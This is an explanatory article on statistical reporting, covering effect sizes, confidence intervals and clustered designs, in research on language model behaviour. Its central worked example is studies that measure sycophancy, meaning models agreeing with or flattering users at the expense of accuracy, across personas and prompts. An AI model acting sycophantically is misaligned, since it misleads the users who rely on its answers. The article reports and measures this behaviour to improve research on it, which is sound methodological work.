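# Pearson r and Cohen's d in studies of language model behaviour: when they overstate the evidence and how to report effects

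## What r and d measure, and the kind of study that reports them

Pearson r and Cohen's d are two common measures of the size of an effect. Pearson r measures how closely two scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1, when every point lies on a falling line, to 1, when every point lies on a rising line, and is near 0 when there is no linear trend. Cohen's d is the difference between the means of two groups, measured in standard deviations. Both come from research on people, mainly psychology. Researchers who study language model behaviour have adopted them, along with personality questionnaires, experimental conditions and significance tests.

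Both r and d can be large when the evidence behind them is weak. A psychologist with 275 participants has data from 275 people, whereas a researcher with a few graphics cards can generate a million replies from a language model. How much evidence those replies provide depends on how the researcher chose the prompts, scored the text and grouped the scores, which readers can't tell from r or d.

### How the studies work

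A typical study tests several language models, often small ones, which here means models with roughly 0.5 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). These usually have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The researchers write a list of prompts and, in many cases, a list of personas. A persona is a character that they tell the model to play, usually in its system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. Each model then answers the prompts under each persona. Many studies collect several replies to the same prompt because a model normally picks its words with some randomness, which researchers control through the temperature setting. Others switch the randomness off by using "greedy decoding", in which the model always takes the most probable next word or piece of a word, so a second run would in principle repeat the first.

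The replies are text, so they have to be scored before researchers can calculate r or d. Researchers can use an answer key if the questions have right answers, or a program that looks for keywords if the replies follow a fixed format. For anything looser, they often use a judge model, a language model that scores the replies of other models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of chatbots, tested 275 roles and 240 questions on three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. A judge model, gpt-4.1-mini, rated how well the replies expressed each role. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of training methods that protect a model against picking up bad traits, used 20 open-ended questions with ten replies to each. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for a trait such as "evil".

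In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models four questions about giving up smoking. Each question opened with one of twelve self-descriptions, from a 16-year-old student to a retired pharmacist, so the persona was the user's and not the model's. They asked everything with and without an extra system prompt that listed the facts every user should get. Five repeats of each combination produced 2,880 replies. A program, rather than a judge model, counted the words in each reply and looked for seven kinds of medical fact. The researchers averaged the five repeats before running any statistical tests, because repeats of one question are not independent. That left 48 pairs of averages per model, each pair comparing replies with and without the extra prompt.

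For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the extra prompt shortened the replies by 662 words on average, and d was −4.86. That is enormous by the usual labels, under which 0.8 is already large. It is partly due to the averaging, which removed random variation from the denominator. Yousefi and colleagues report the difference in words and its interval (624 to 700 words shorter) next to d, so readers can see what the −4.86 refers to.

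### r and d on six invented personas

Six made-up data points are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that one model plays six personas. Each has an agreeableness score from 1 to 7 and a sycophancy rate, the percentage of prompts on which the model sides with the user. (Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy.)

| Persona | Agreeableness x | Sycophancy y (%) | x − 4 | y − 20 | Product |
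|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 14 | −3 | −6 | 18 |
| B | 2 | 11 | −2 | −9 | 18 |
| C | 3 | 23 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| D | 5 | 17 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| E | 6 | 29 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| F | 7 | 26 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

The mean, the sum of the scores divided by their number, is 4 for agreeableness and 20 percent for sycophancy. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. For sycophancy, the squares of the six deviations in the fifth column add up to 252. Dividing by 5, one less than the number of scores, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, so for sycophancy it is 7.1 / √6 = 2.9 points. It estimates how much the mean would vary across repeats of the study, each with six new personas of the same kind. Using more personas would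 shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, which describes how much personas differ. Halving the standard error takes four times as many personas.

Pearson r compares the products in the last column with the largest total they could reach:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

x̄ and ȳ are the two means, and Σ means "add up over all personas". The products sum to 66. The squared deviations sum to 28 for x and 252 for y, so r = 66 / √(28 × 252) = 66 / 84 = 0.79. A persona that is above the mean on both scores, or below it on both, raises r. Personas C and D lower it because each is above the mean on one score and below it on the other. The square of r, here 0.62, is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in sycophancy that a straight line in agreeableness accounts for. The steepness of that line does not affect r, so if all six sycophancy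 rates were twice as high, the line would be twice as steep and r would still be 0.79.

For d the personas have to form two groups. Put A, B and C in a low-agreeableness group and D, E and F in a high one. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual formula for two independent groups:

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √( ((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

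The denominator of d is the pooled standard deviation, a weighted combination of the spreads within the two groups. Researchers can use other denominators, and whichever one they choose is called the standardiser. The high group averages 24 percent and the low group 16 percent. Both groups have a standard deviation of 6.2, so d = 8 / 6.2 = 1.28.

Many articles call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested these benchmarks, but Lakens calls them arbitrary and gives the example of an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates with a d of only 0.1. A more concrete way to interpret d is to convert it to the chance that a randomly picked member of the higher group outscores a randomly picked member of the lower one. If both groups follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with equal spread, that chance is 64 percent for d = 0.5 and about 82 percent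 for d = 1.28.

Cohen's d also tends to be a little too high in small samples. The corrected version, Hedges' g, multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of observations. For the six personas, this reduces d from 1.28 to 1.02. At N = 275, it changes d by less than 0.3 percent.

### The size of an effect and the evidence for it

An r of 0.79 and a d of 1.28 are both large, but six personas are hardly any evidence. The p-value and the confidence interval are the standard ways to account for the amount of evidence.

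A p-value is calculated from a test statistic, a number that grows as the data depart from what a hypothesis predicts. That hypothesis is usually the null hypothesis, that there is no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the null hypothesis. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is at or below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a small p-value does not show which assumption failed. The null hypothesis may be false, the observations may not have been independent, or someone may have selected the result for its small p.

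For a correlation, the test statistic is t = r / √((1 − r²)/(n − 2)), where n is the number of pairs of scores. The six personas give t = 2.54 and a two-sided p-value of 0.064. A two-sided test counts a strong correlation in either direction as a departure from zero, while a one-sided test counts only the direction the researcher predicted. When the data go in the predicted direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, here 0.032, so the correlation across the six personas is significant only under the one-sided test. However, a one-sided test cannot detect an effect in the opposite direction, because the p-value approaches 1 as that effect gets stronger.

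The t-test comparing the two groups of the same personas gives a two-sided p of 0.19, even though d is "large". This p-value is higher than the 0.064 for r because splitting the personas into two groups ignores how much they differed within each group.

A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. If researchers repeatedly computed such intervals in valid applications, 95 percent of them would contain the true value. An interval shows both the size of an effect and the strength of the evidence for it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Yousefi and colleagues found that their system prompt raised the share of replies naming a prescription medicine by 11 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 25. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial improvement and with no improvement.

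For r the interval needs a detour. Since r cannot pass 1, estimates near 1 have little room above them and more below, and a symmetrical "plus or minus" would be wrong. The statistician Ronald Fisher's solution was to stretch the scale:

z = atanh(r) = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

On the stretched scale the errors are close to normally distributed, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z. The inverse function, tanh, converts both ends back to r. For the six personas, z = 1.06 and the standard error is 1/√3 = 0.58. The interval runs from −0.07 to 2.19 for z and from −0.07 to 0.98 for r, so the data are compatible with zero correlation and with almost any positive one.

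The strongest correlation in the study that follows is r = 0.868 across 275 personas, which gives a z of 1.325 with a standard error of 0.061. The interval for z is 1.206 to 1.444, which converts to about 0.84 to 0.89 for r. This narrow range holds only if the personas are independent. If many of them are variations on a few types, the n in the formula is too large and the true interval is wider.

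Humphreys, Puth and colleagues (2018) checked Fisher's method by simulation in *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic*. They drew 1,000 samples for each of several true correlations from 0 to 0.9, with 10, 20 or 30 observations per sample, and the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value between 93 and 96 percent of the time. Their simulated scores were normally distributed, unlike sycophancy rates clustered near 0 or 100 percent. The interval takes a minute to calculate, but among 26 recent articles in an ecology journal that had a correlation as a main result, Humphreys and colleagues found only one that gave it.

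### Agreeableness and sycophancy in 13 small models

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, asked whether a model becomes more sycophantic when it plays a more agreeable character. They tested 13 open-weight models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters with 275 personas. One persona is a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing manufacturers, and another is a monk who has taken a vow of poverty and prays for the suffering of the world. The personas came without agreeableness ratings, so the researchers measured agreeableness with 40 items from the NEO-IPIP, a public-domain personality questionnaire, using ten items each on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Half the items in each set describe an agreeable person and half a disagreeable one. The model under test rated how accurately each item described the persona on a five-point scale. The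 researchers then reversed the scores for the disagreeable items and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. Each model therefore produced its own agreeableness scores for the 275 personas, as well as the replies used to measure sycophancy.

The sycophancy test consists of 4,950 prompts, 150 in each of 33 categories such as parenting, immigration policy and conspiracy theories. In each prompt, a user states a debatable opinion and asks for agreement. For instance, one user wants to abolish school grades and asks whether it isn't clear that this would improve education. Shah and colleagues report 1,361,250 persona-prompt pairs per model, which is 275 times 4,950, so each of the 275 personas answered every prompt. They used greedy decoding and took one reply per pair. They also ran each model on all the prompts without a persona, as a baseline.

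The instructions told the model to begin its reply with one of four phrases, and a program rather than a judge model scored the replies. It scored "agree" as 1, "disagree" as 0, and both "partially agree" and "partially disagree" as 0.5. If a reply did not start with any of these, the program searched the rest of it for keywords and dropped the reply if it found none. A persona's sycophancy rate is the average score of the remaining replies. This rate measures agreement, which is not necessarily sycophancy. The opinions have no correct answer, and a persona may agree because the view suits the character. Prompts in which a second user asserts the opposite opinion would help to separate sycophancy from this kind of agreement, but Shah and colleagues describe none.

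To obtain d, they split the personas at the median agreeableness score, separately for each model, and compared the mean sycophancy of the high and low halves. They tested the one-sided hypothesis that the high half would be more sycophantic, with a significance threshold of 0.05. The table below gives their results for all 13 models. This report adds the intervals, calculated with Fisher's formula from the printed r and n = 275, assuming independent personas. The last column is the difference between the two halves in percentage points.

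| Model | r | 95% interval for r | Two-sided p for r | d | One-sided p for the group difference | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.005 | −0.11 to 0.12 | 0.931 | −0.06 | 0.684 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.08 | 0.0007 | −0.33 | 0.997 | −4.8 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.84 | <0.0001 | 1.09 | <0.0001 | 4.5 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.70 | <0.0001 | 0.88 | <0.0001 | 6.5 |
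| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.51 | <0.0001 | 0.46 | 0.0001 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.74 | <0.0001 | 0.68 | <0.0001 | 6.7 |
| Yi 6B Chat | −0.29 | −0.39 to −0.18 | <0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.476 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.48 to 0.64 | <0.0001 | 0.66 | <0.0001 | 8.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.853 | 0.82 to 0.88 | <0.0001 | 1.282 | <0.0001 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.49 | <0.0001 | 0.56 | <0.0001 | 4.4 |
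| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.868 | 0.84 to 0.89 | <0.0001 | 1.117 | <0.0001 | 8.1 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.33 | 0.0002 | 0.49 | <0.0001 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.475 | −0.56 to −0.38 | <0.0001 | −0.60 | 1.000 | −1.5 |

Nine models show a significant positive correlation. MiniCPM4 is the clearest case of good evidence for a small effect. Its p-value for r is 0.0002, but agreeableness accounts for under 5 percent of the variance in sycophancy, and the high and low halves differ by 2.4 points. Llama's r is far higher, at 0.868, but its raw numbers are also modest. It agreed 9.1 percent of the time in the high half and 1.0 percent in the low half.

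A steeper line can have a smaller r. Shah and colleagues also fitted straight lines, and sycophancy rises by 0.86 per unit of agreeableness for SmolLM3 and by 0.35 for Llama. Yet SmolLM3's r is less than half of Llama's, because its personas scatter widely around the line and differ little in agreeableness.

The main results table gives the other four models the same verdict, "fail to reject", but their results differ. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with practically everything under every persona. Its scores sit at the top of the scale, where differences between personas cannot show (a ceiling effect), so we can learn nothing about agreeableness from its r of 0.005. In Gemma 3 1B, Yi 6B and GPT-OSS 20B, the more agreeable personas were less sycophantic, and two-sided tests of those correlations are clearly significant. The one-sided tests could not detect this. Shah and colleagues discuss the negative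 correlations and print the two-sided p-values in an appendix, but the main table puts r next to the p-value from the group comparison, which is why Yi's r of −0.29 appears beside a p of 0.476. Yi's d is also hard to interpret, because its "median split" put 258 personas in the high group and 17 in the low. Many tied scores at the median would produce such a split, but Shah and colleagues do not explain it.

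Without a persona (the baseline), Llama agreed at a rate of 36 percent, four times the rate of its high-agreeableness half. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the personas averaged below the model's own baseline. Shah and colleagues summarise this with their Trait-Truthfulness Gap, which is (persona rate − baseline rate) × (1 + agreeableness). Its average is negative in all nine, and they acknowledge that giving a model a persona often reduces sycophancy. The correlation therefore concerns differences among personas. Somebody who read only the r of 0.87 could easily conclude that agreeable personas make Llama more sycophantic than it is by default, when on average they made it less sycophantic.

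Shah and colleagues report a largest d of 2.33 in their abstract and attribute it to SmolLM3 in their introduction, but their tables give 0.46 for that model and a maximum of 1.28, for OLMo. For two groups, d is approximately t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). SmolLM3 has t = 3.74 with groups of 149 and 126, which gives a d of about 0.45, whereas a d of 2.33 would require a t of about 19. The tables are therefore almost certainly right and the 2.33 a mistake, but it remains in the abstract published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

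Shah and colleagues count a model as showing the effect only if a majority of six tests are significant. They report that all nine models passed all six, but they never list the six together. Three are group comparisons, and the other three are presumably the two correlation tests (Pearson's and one based on ranks) and the regression. They say an appendix validates the automatic scoring against human annotation, but it contains only the scoring rules. They do not say how many replies the program dropped, or who or what wrote the personas, and they mention no correction for testing 13 models.

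They also report no confidence interval for r or d. The interval printed next to each difference between the halves is for the mean of the high half. Llama's runs from 7.5 to 10.7 percent, around a mean of 9.1. An interval for the difference itself can be calculated from the published t of 9.53. Dividing the difference of 8.1 points by 9.53 gives a standard error of 0.85, and so an interval of roughly 6.4 to 9.8 points, again assuming that the personas are independent.

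## Deciding what counts as one observation, and how many are needed

The intervals in the table above use an n of 275, the number of personas. Each model produced 1,361,250 replies, which Shah and colleagues first averaged into one sycophancy rate per persona. Treating each reply as a separate observation would have made the standard error of z about 70 times smaller. Averaging was the right choice because replies that share a persona or a prompt tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 of them contain far less information than 10,000 unrelated replies.

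Suppose a researcher sends a single prompt to a model 10,000 times and the model sides with the user in 70 percent of the replies. The researcher knows the model's rate on that prompt to within one percentage point, but has learned almost nothing about its rate on other prompts. The model has no memory of earlier conversations, so one reply does not influence the next, but all 10,000 replies share whatever is peculiar about the prompt, such as its tone or the opinion in it. Counting dependent observations as if they were independent, which statisticians call pseudoreplication, usually makes standard errors and p-values too small.

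### The right unit depends on the claim

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three units. The unit of observation is one reply to one item. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher sampled or manipulated independently, which may be a prompt, a session or a model. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. If a researcher queries each model 20 times and averages the results to compare models, the unit of observation is the reply and the unit of analysis is the model. Lin compares this to a reading experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, producing 40 observations from one person.

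Asking what another team could change without making a claim false helps researchers choose the right unit for it. The table applies this question to the study of agreeableness and sycophancy.

| Claim | What a second study could change | Unit of analysis | Number in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sides with these users at this rate when it plays these personas | Only the random choice of words | Reply | 1,361,250 per model |
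| More agreeable personas are more sycophantic on these prompts | The personas | Persona | 275 |
| The same personas would show this pattern on other prompts | The prompts | Prompt | 4,950, in 33 categories |
| The pattern holds in small models generally | The models | Model | 13 |

A claim can cover several rows at once. The standard error for a claim about new personas and new prompts has to include the variation among both. Shah and colleagues' tests with n = 275 therefore support a claim about new personas of the same kind answering the same 4,950 prompts, but they do not measure how much the correlation would change with different prompts. Calculating r separately within each of the 33 categories would be a simple first check.

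If the 275 personas overlapped so much that they gave only as much information as 92 independent ones, the interval for Llama's r would widen from 0.84–0.89 to 0.81–0.91. This would hardly matter for a correlation that strong, but MiniCPM4's r of 0.22 would have an interval of 0.02–0.41.

Benchmark designers face the same choice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions ("benchmark accuracy") from its performance on the wider population of similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). The two estimates can be similar but have very different margins of error.

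### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language research for this same problem, using a thought experiment that Coleman had proposed in 1964. Two experimenters test whether people do a task, such as spelling, better with nouns or with verbs. In fact there is no difference. Each experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and then recruits participants. By chance, the first picks easier nouns and the second picks easier verbs, so both get statistically significant results, but in opposite directions.

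Both experimenters are right about the words they used, but they wrongly generalise to all nouns and verbs. Recruiting more participants would make them more confident without correcting the mistake. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The analysis treats a fixed effect as constant, whereas a random effect varies across a population that the study only samples. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, point out that each of Clark's experimenters treated 20 words as if they were the entire population. In a study of language models, the prompts take the place of the words.

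Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, found the same fallacy in claims about what GPT-4 could do. They gave the model lists of two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how often the first word appeared. They used five list lengths and four versions of the task, with 500 queries for each combination, or 10,000 in all. With 20 items, GPT-4 counted correctly 48.2 percent of the time in the original version. Putting the list before the question instead of after it raised accuracy to 76.2 percent. Replacing the fruits in the original version with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy to 29.6 percent, and making "mango" appear with a probability of 70 percent instead of 50 percent lowered it to 30.8 percent.

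GPT-4's score of 48.2 percent on 500 queries has a usual margin of error of 4.4 points either way. That margin covers only the random choice of lists, while changing the wording of the prompt shifted the score by 28 points. Ball and colleagues conclude that such a margin is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but a researcher who tests one wording of a prompt still can't tell from the replies how much another wording would change the result.

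### The design effect

The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of replies per cluster, such as a prompt, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. If replies to the same prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, the ICC is 0, the design effect is 1 and every reply counts as a full observation. If all replies to a prompt get the same score, the ICC is 1, the design effect is m and each prompt counts as one observation. The effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect, and the standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

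For example, *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini, from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, on 350 prompts that press the model to flatter or agree with the user. Each prompt ran under three conditions: no extra system prompt, a short instruction to challenge false premises, and a long step-by-step procedure for checking them. A judge model rated each reply's sycophancy from 1 to 5.

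The design has 8 × 350 × 3 = 8,400 combinations, but the data contain 8,830 replies. Three combinations are missing, and Keough ran 136 others more than once, apparently because some batches had failed. Of those 136, 87 appear five times, so each counts five times as much in every average as a combination that appears once. Keough recalculated the main averages with one reply per combination, and they barely changed.

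The bigger problem is that the main tests treated all 8,830 replies as independent, although each prompt accounts for about 25 of them. Keough acknowledges this and reports an ICC by prompt of 0.171. Even an ICC this small matters here, because the formula multiplies it by m − 1. With m = 25.2, the formula gives 1 + 24.2 × 0.171, or about 5.15, so the effective sample is about 1,716 replies. The square root of 5.15 is 2.3, so by Keough's estimate the published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

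The main effects were still statistically significant in a test that accounted for the clustering. Without extra instructions, the average sycophancy score was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. Keough compared the generations within each of the 350 prompts using the Friedman test, which is based on ranks, and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁵³. The original test on individual replies gave a somewhat larger test statistic (294 compared with 243) but led to the same conclusion.

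The factor of 2.3 applies strictly to an average over all 25 replies per prompt. The averages without extra instructions cover only about 8 replies per prompt, so at the same ICC their intervals would be about 1.5 times too narrow. The ICC may also differ in that subset, since the extra instructions pushed most scores to the bottom of the scale. For the comparison between generations, 2.3 is probably too large, because all three generations answered the same prompts and differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel out. Keough also flags a test comparing two correlations, 0.30 and 0.50, that used the formula for independent samples even though both correlations came from the same 350 prompts.

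As the same query is repeated more times, the effective sample size for that item approaches 1/ICC but never exceeds it. At an ICC of 0.50, for example, no number of repeats is equivalent to more than two independent judgements. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times. The ICC on one benchmark was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the instructions, so the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

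### Ways to analyse clustered replies

The simplest remedy is to average the replies within each unit of analysis and run an ordinary test on the averages. This suits a claim about personas when the variation among a persona's replies is of no interest. Lin notes that averaging is mathematically equivalent to a multilevel model if every unit has the same number of replies, so being simple is no reason to reject it. But averaging changes the denominator of d, which can make d much larger.

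Benito-Santos and colleagues are more critical of averaging. They compared language models in English and Spanish, using only three model architectures, on three tasks that were each scored in two ways. A separate paired test for each of the six combinations of task and scoring method would have had three pairs of scores, too few to detect even a large difference. A mixed model (described below) can use all six combinations together. Their objection is serious for very small designs, but matters much less when a study has 275 personas with thousands of replies each.

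If two conditions use the same prompts, researchers can subtract one score from the other for each prompt and analyse the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two models. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Cov, the covariance, is positive when the two models tend to score high on the same prompts. The more they agree about which prompts are hard, the smaller the variance of the difference. This extra precision costs nothing, since the replies already exist.

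Clustered standard errors are useful when the researcher wants to keep the individual replies in the analysis and regards the clustering as a nuisance. Miller gives the formula for a mean score:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of scores and s̄ is their mean. The sum runs over all pairs of different scores in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If the scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found a standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. For MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88.

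Most persona studies have a crossed design, in which every persona answers every prompt. A reply then belongs to two clusters at once, and a standard error that allows for only one of them may still be too small. A crossed mixed model estimates both kinds of variation together. In the notation of the statistics program R, a suitable model would be:

`sycophancy ~ agreeableness + (1 | persona) + (1 + agreeableness | prompt)`

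The first term is the average effect of agreeableness. The second gives each persona its own general level of sycophancy. The third gives each prompt its own level and lets the effect of agreeableness vary from prompt to prompt. Leaving out that variation means assuming that agreeableness has the same effect on every prompt, which is the assumption Clark criticised. If the scores can take only a few values and many are at the bottom or top of the scale, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, recommends checking the results against a mixed model for ordered categories.

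The cluster bootstrap makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. The researcher draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, then recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the standard error. Drawing individual replies instead would again treat replies from the same cluster as independent. Lin recommends the cluster bootstrap as a check on another method, and warns that it does not make up for having few clusters.

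None of these methods works well with few clusters. With fewer than about 20, ordinary clustered standard errors can be too small, and Lin advises adding versions corrected for small samples. This threshold is a rule of thumb, since the safe number also depends on the ICC and on how equal the clusters are in size. Lin gives a similar figure, about 20 language models, for multilevel models that treat each language model as a cluster. With fewer than five language models, Lin considers every clustered method highly unreliable, and the results should not be generalised beyond the models tested. The 13 models in the persona study fall between these limits, and dependence between related models reduces their effective number.

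A sample that looks large enough can also come from only a few clusters. In Yousefi and colleagues' study, the 48 pairs of averages per model come from four questions. Their interval for the change in the length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies is as wide as it would be if the 48 pairs were independent. That is reasonable for a claim about those four questions, but a claim about other questions on giving up smoking would rest on only four clusters.

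### How many personas, prompts and samples to collect

Because each source of variation has its own sample size, a researcher can calculate in advance where extra replies would help. Take an invented study in which 275 personas answer 20 prompts, with 10 samples of each reply. That makes 55,000 replies. Sycophancy is scored from 0 to 1. The standard deviation is 0.05 between personas and 0.20 between prompts, and the residual standard deviation, which covers everything else and varies afresh with each sample, is 0.45. For a claim about new personas and new prompts, the standard error of the average sycophancy rate is

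√( 0.05²/275 + 0.20²/20 + 0.45²/55,000 ) = √( 0.000009 + 0.002000 + 0.000004 ) = 0.045

The naive calculation divides the total standard deviation, 0.495, by the square root of 55,000, which gives a standard error of 0.002. This implies a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, but the real one is about 9 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 prompts.

| Personas | Prompts | Samples of each reply | Total replies | Standard error for new prompts |
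|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | 20 | 1 | 5,500 | 0.045 |
| 275 | 20 | 10 | 55,000 | 0.045 |
| 275 | 20 | 100 | 550,000 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.045 |
| 275 | 200 | 1 | 55,000 | 0.015 |
| 275 | 450 | 1 | 123,750 | 0.010 |

Taking 100 samples instead of one requires a hundred times as many replies and leaves the standard error unchanged to three decimal places. Using the original 55,000 replies on 200 prompts with one sample each cuts the standard error by two thirds. But if the claim is only about the 20 prompts in the study, the prompt term drops out of the formula and the standard error for new personas is 0.004.

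The calculation changes when comparing conditions. Suppose the researcher splits the personas into a more agreeable and a less agreeable half. If each half answered its own 20 prompts, the standard error of the difference between their average rates would be 0.064, because one half might get prompts that are easier to agree with. If both halves answer the same prompts, the prompt term cancels and the standard error falls to 0.007.

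Pairing removes only the prompt effects that are the same in both conditions. The difference between the halves may itself vary from prompt to prompt, for example if agreeable personas give in more readily on parenting than on immigration policy. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, it adds 0.10²/20 to the variance and raises the standard error from 0.007 to 0.023. More samples per prompt can't reduce this added variance. With 200 prompts and one sample each, the standard error would be 0.010.

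Once a comparison is paired, sampling several answers to each question can become worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates "prediction noise", the variation between a model's answers to the same question, from "data noise", the variation that comes from which questions were drawn. The two variances add up to the total variance. Averaging many answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise.

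Wang found, across many pairs of models, that models of similar ability tend to succeed on the same questions. Pairing therefore removes much of the data noise, and what remains of it is typically smaller than the prediction noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with about 50 percent accuracy must differ by 12 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated samples lowers it to between 2 and 4. The invented study behaves similarly if the effect does not vary between prompts. Going from one sample to ten almost halves the standard error of the paired difference, from 0.014 to 0.007. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers and did not correct for clustered questions, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may be different for sycophancy.

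Random variation also depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) analysed 12,000 replies to a request for new uses for plastic bottles, and repeated sampling accounted for 11 to 34 percent of the variance in the scores.

Greedy decoding hides prediction noise but does not make a set of prompts more representative. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into a certain "true" and every other chance into a certain "false", which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. The persona study used greedy decoding, so getting exactly the same correlations in a second run would not be evidence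 that they hold for other prompts.

For a correlation across personas, the number of personas needed follows from Fisher's formula:

n = 3 + ( (1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r) )²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and the 0.84 is for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the true correlation is r. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires 85 personas, 0.2 requires 194 and 0.1 requires 783. A study with 275 independent personas can reliably detect correlations of about 0.17 or more.

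These figures are for the correlation between measured scores, which noise weakens. In the invented study, personas differ by only 0.05, so their average rates need to be measured precisely. If agreeableness and the personas' true sycophancy rates correlate at 0.5, the expected r is about 0.42 with ten samples of each reply and 0.22 with one. Extra samples therefore do not help estimate the average rate on new prompts, but they are valuable for a correlation across personas, and extra prompts help with both.

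To compare two conditions on the same prompts, Miller uses an analogous formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the paired differences) / δ²

Here n is the number of independent prompts and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Miller's example uses a variance of 1/9 and a difference of 3 percentage points, which requires 969 questions. The variance appears to be a slip. The example assumes that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and correlated at 0.5, which implies a variance of 1/12 and would lower the number to 727. With either variance, 20 prompts are far too few to detect a difference of that size.

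If a judge model scores the replies, the choice of judge also adds variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 replies from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 44 percent of the variance, and their disagreements about particular replies made up another 17 percent. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats of each judgement would cut only a further 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

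These calculations require estimates of the standard deviations. Messing recommends getting them from a small pilot study that varies every factor that matters. Lin warns against taking them from research on people, because models' replies usually vary less than people's.

### Prompts that nobody drew at random

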